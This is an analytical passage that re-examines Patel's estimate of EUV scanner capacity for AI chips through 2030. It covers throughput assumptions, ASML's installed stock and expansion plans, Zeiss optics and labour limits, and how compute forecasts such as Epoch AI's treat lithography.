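Patel rounds the number of scanners needed for each gigawatt of AI chips made per year to three and a half. He counts 250 to 300 scanners already installed, adds 70 for 2026 and 80 for 2027, and assumes annual output grows to 100 by 2030. That gives about 700 scanners, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made only AI chips.

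The scanners will also print chips for phones, PCs and other products. If those took half of the scanners' capacity, 100 gigawatts would be left for AI. Patel compares the full 200 gigawatts with Sam Altman's wish for a gigawatt a week at OpenAI, which would take about a quarter of the world's EUV capacity.

The number of passes per gigawatt will also change. On ASML's July call, Fouquet said the newest DRAM generations use more EUV layers. If each DRAM wafer needed eight passes instead of about five, a gigawatt would take about 2.5 million passes and 4.2 scanners, and 700 scanners would support about 165 gigawatts. The chips might do more computing per watt, so fewer gigawatts wouldn't necessarily mean less computing power.

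### Why throughput matters so much

The estimate of 75 wafers an hour is far below the throughput that ASML advertises. The table changes the throughput and keeps Patel's other assumptions. The advertised throughput of the two models comes from Tom's Hardware.

| Wafers per hour | Basis | Scanners per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Patel's assumption | 3.4 | about 205 |
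| 110 | About half the NXE:3800E's rated speed | 2.3 | about 305 |
| 230 | NXE:3800E, as rated | 1.1 | about 635 |
| 260 | NXE:3800F, as rated | 1.0 | about 715 |

The last two rows are unrealistic. A scanner's throughput rating assumes a particular dose of light for each wafer and a steady supply of wafers. In production, many layers need a higher dose, and the scanner also loses time to reticle changes, test wafers and waiting for other equipment.

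Suppose a scanner rated at about 220 wafers an hour spends 16 seconds on each wafer, with an invented split of ten seconds to expose it and six to move and align it. Doubling the dose adds ten seconds and cuts the rate to about 138 wafers an hour. To fall from there to 75, the scanner would have to spend nearly half of its available time without a product wafer to expose. That could happen, but 75 looks like a cautious estimate for the newest machines.

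The older NXE:3400C printed about half its rated number of wafers over a full day in a memory maker's test. At the same proportion, the NXE:3800E would print about 110 wafers an hour, so the table includes that speed.

Patel says he is ignoring improvements in throughput for simplicity, but they could be large by 2030. If the 300 scanners now installed are rated at an average of 170 wafers an hour, and another 480 rated at an average of 245 join them by 2030, the average for the whole stock would be about 216, or 27% higher than today. If actual throughput rose by the same proportion, his figure of 75 would become 95, even without upgrades to the older machines.

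### The installed stock in 2030

Patel's count of 700 scanners is also out of date. Starting with 300 and adding 65, 85 and 110 low-NA scanners for 2026 to 2028 gives 560 at the end of 2028. The total for 2030 depends on how many more ASML ships in 2029 and 2030.

| After 2028 | Built in 2029 | Built in 2030 | Installed at end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year at 3.4 scanners each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
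| Output stays at 110 | 110 | 110 | 780 | about 230 |
| Output grows 30% a year | 143 | 186 | about 890 | about 260 |
| Output doubles in 2029, then stays there | 220 | 220 | 1,000 | about 295 |

Doubling annual output for two years would bring the installed stock to 1,000 scanners, only 28% more than the 780 it would reach if output stayed flat. By 2030 chipmakers will have been accumulating scanners for more than a decade, so even a year of very high output adds a modest fraction to what they already own. Tripling output to 330 in both years would bring the stock to 1,220, 56% more than in the flat case.

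The effect on chips made during 2030 is smaller still. Scanners that arrive evenly through the year work for about half of it on average, so the flat case has the equivalent of 725 scanners running for all of 2030 and the doubled case has 890, a difference of 23%. Installation time and the months needed to make a chip would reduce the difference further.

The damping fades if the higher output continues. Producing 220 scanners a year from 2029 would bring the stock to 2,100 by the end of 2035, 58% more than the 1,330 reached at 110 a year, and the gap would keep growing.

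A large installed stock also makes small upgrades more valuable. Making all 560 scanners 10% faster would add as much capacity as 56 new ones, half a year's output at ASML's planned rate for 2028. According to StatementDog's transcript, ASML offers upgrades for every version of its EUV machines and plans more in 2027 and 2028, and customers have asked it to speed them up. Switching existing scanners from phone chips to AI chips could also raise AI chip output sooner than building new scanners, although Patel argues that most of that shift has already happened.

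These totals could be too high or too low. Using Patel's lower figure of 250 for the current stock would reduce the total in every row by 50. None of the cases allows for retirements, and if the 75 scanners sold from 2018 to 2020 were retired by 2030, the flat case would fall to 705. High-NA scanners would add to the totals.

### Reading plans as ceilings

Patel, an informed outsider, said in March that even with a very aggressive expansion of its supply chain, ASML would reach only a little over 100 scanners a year by the end of the decade. That upper limit was close to what ASML already expected at the time. By October, ASML was planning for about 110 low-NA scanners in 2028, two years earlier than Patel had thought possible, and was looking for more.

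The difference may be slightly larger than it looks. Patel's figure of about 70 for 2026 probably includes high-NA machines, since ASML expects to sell four or five of those in addition to 65 low-NA ones. If his figure of 100 also includes them, fewer than 100 of those scanners would be low-NA.

ASML's earlier plan for 90 low-NA scanners a year by 2025 or 2026 turned out to be too high, because demand weakened and ASML slowed its expansion. Its plans have been both too low and too high because ASML bases them on expected demand. A plan is close to ASML's maximum output only for the next year or so, when it is too late to order many more modules.

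ASML also has not yet built the 110 scanners. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, it delivered only 87% to 90% of its initial target for the year. A similar shortfall in 2028 would mean about 97 scanners, which would make Patel's estimate more plausible.

His error affects chip production less than the yearly count of scanners. ASML's plans imply 780 machines by 2030 if output then stays flat, 11% more than his 700. The throughput assumption matters more, since changing it from 75 to 110 wafers an hour raises estimated chip production by 47%.

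### Optics, skilled labour and testing

Patel first argues for a hard limit on the grounds that a shortage of any one main component can hold up the scanner. The light source comes from San Diego, the reticle stage from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics from Europe, each with its own chain of specialised suppliers.

The optics are the clearest example. Patel estimates that each scanner needs about 18 mirrors. That comes to about 1,200 mirrors for ASML's 2026 plan, 2,000 for 110 scanners and 4,000 for 220. The mirrors need extremely thin, even coatings, and a small defect in the coating or curvature can ruin one. He calls the work artisanal and guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it.

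Spending more doesn't quickly produce experienced workers. If output per worker stays the same and nobody leaves, raising output by 30% in a year means 23% of the staff have been there for less than a year. If output doubles in a year, half the staff are new. Experienced workers must train them while building more scanners, so output per worker would probably fall at first. Jacobs reports that ASML was already spending more on hiring and training but still faced labour shortages in the Netherlands.

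Testing adds to the delay. Patel notes that ASML assembles and tests a scanner, takes it apart, ships it on several aircraft, and assembles and tests it again in the customer's fab. The parts move very fast but must line up to within about a nanometre, so skipping a check could leave a chipmaker with a machine that ruins wafers.

But ASML thinks it could save time on testing. According to ANP, Dassen told reporters that much of the factory's work is testing and that ASML was discussing the test protocols with customers. He thought ASML could reduce the testing without lowering quality. ASML's fast shipments in 2022 had already shown that customers in a hurry would accept machines before the final factory tests.

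The optics may also be less of a limit than they appear. Fouquet said in October that Zeiss was not the limiting factor, according to Khaleej Times. This is good evidence that Zeiss can support ASML's current plans, but not that it could support 220 scanners a year.

A recent shortage of immersion scanners, ASML's most advanced DUV machines, shows that the effects of a low forecast can look like a limit on optics capacity. In 2025 ASML had Zeiss prepare for far fewer of these machines than customers wanted in 2026. Dassen said this was why immersion output was low in the first half of 2026, and that it would be much higher in the second. ASML still expected to ship about 130 for the year, roughly as many as in 2025, so Zeiss evidently recovered within months. However, Zeiss was making a different product and returning to a level it had already reached, which is much easier than doubling its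 output of EUV mirrors.

Patel's explanation is based partly on companies' expectations rather than physical limits. He says that each company in the supply chain plans for slightly less than its customer asks for. These shortfalls compound, so if four companies in a row each prepare for 90% of what their customer forecasts, the last one prepares for about 66% of the original demand.

Takeoff-level demand would probably remove much of this caution. A gigawatt of data centres costs $50 billion by Patel's figure, so at 3.4 scanners per gigawatt, one scanner prints the chips for almost $15 billion of data centres every year, more than 50 times the scanner's price. Customers could easily pay suppliers to build halls, train staff and make spare mirrors long before anyone needed them. If they paid double for 110 scanners, the extra €26 billion would be almost six times the roughly €4.5 billion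 that ASML and its suppliers had to invest for its 2022 expansion plan.

Even if customers paid for an expansion, ASML couldn't raise output immediately. If takeoff-level demand became obvious in early 2027, ASML might deliver about 90 low-NA scanners that year, a few more than planned. In 2028 it might deliver 120 to 130 by assembling them faster and using the last modules it could order in time. Growth of 30% a year would bring output to 186 by 2030, and ASML grew at close to that rate from 2018 to 2022 under less pressure. Output of 220 by 2030 seems possible, since customers would have given ASML three years' notice and paid for the expansion. Reaching 220 in 2029 would mean raising annual output by 90 to 100 scanners in one year, more than four times the increase planned for 2026.

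These figures are rough, and the later ones are the least certain. A takeoff might also change the limits if AI systems became able to plan production, analyse test results or help train technicians. These systems would still have to work with the buildings and machine tools that existed at the time.

### How compute forecasts handle lithography

Patel's estimate of AI computing power includes scanners directly, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* accounts for them only through the supply of finished wafers. The Epoch report estimates what share of the world's advanced logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging (TSMC's method of joining processors and memory) went into AI chips from early 2024 to the end of 2025. It names these three as the main bottlenecks and has no separate entry for lithography.

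That choice suits the period because Epoch AI says all three components had been in tight supply since 2023, while ASML's sales suggest it could have delivered more EUV scanners in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's figures cover past production, so they don't show how far it could grow.

The same approach would be riskier for 2030. Logic wafers and high-bandwidth memory both depend on EUV, so a forecast that extended their recent growth could require more scanners than ASML will have built. One way to check is to convert the forecast wafers into EUV passes and compare the total with what the likely stock of machines could perform.

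The result depends on whether the number of scanners is projected from ASML's past sales or from its plans. ASML sold an average of 48 EUV scanners a year from 2023 to 2025. Taking that average as its capacity gives about 540 machines at the end of 2030, enough for 160 gigawatts a year on Patel's assumptions. ASML's current plans lead to 780 machines and about 230 gigawatts, even with no growth after 2028. The forecast based on past sales is much lower because it treats sales from three years of mostly weak demand as the limit of ASML's supply.

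Patel based his numbers on expected production plans and his judgement of how fast suppliers could expand. This is better than using past sales, but the estimate still depends on what the industry expected in early 2026. Estimating output from physical limits would require knowing how many mirrors Zeiss could make with more equipment, how long it takes to train its staff, and how many cabins ASML could add. ASML will update its long-term outlook for investors on 10 June 2027 and may then give capacity figures beyond 2028. Unless customers have begun to ask for takeoff-level quantities by then, those figures will also describe a smaller expansion than customers would fund if demand reached that level.
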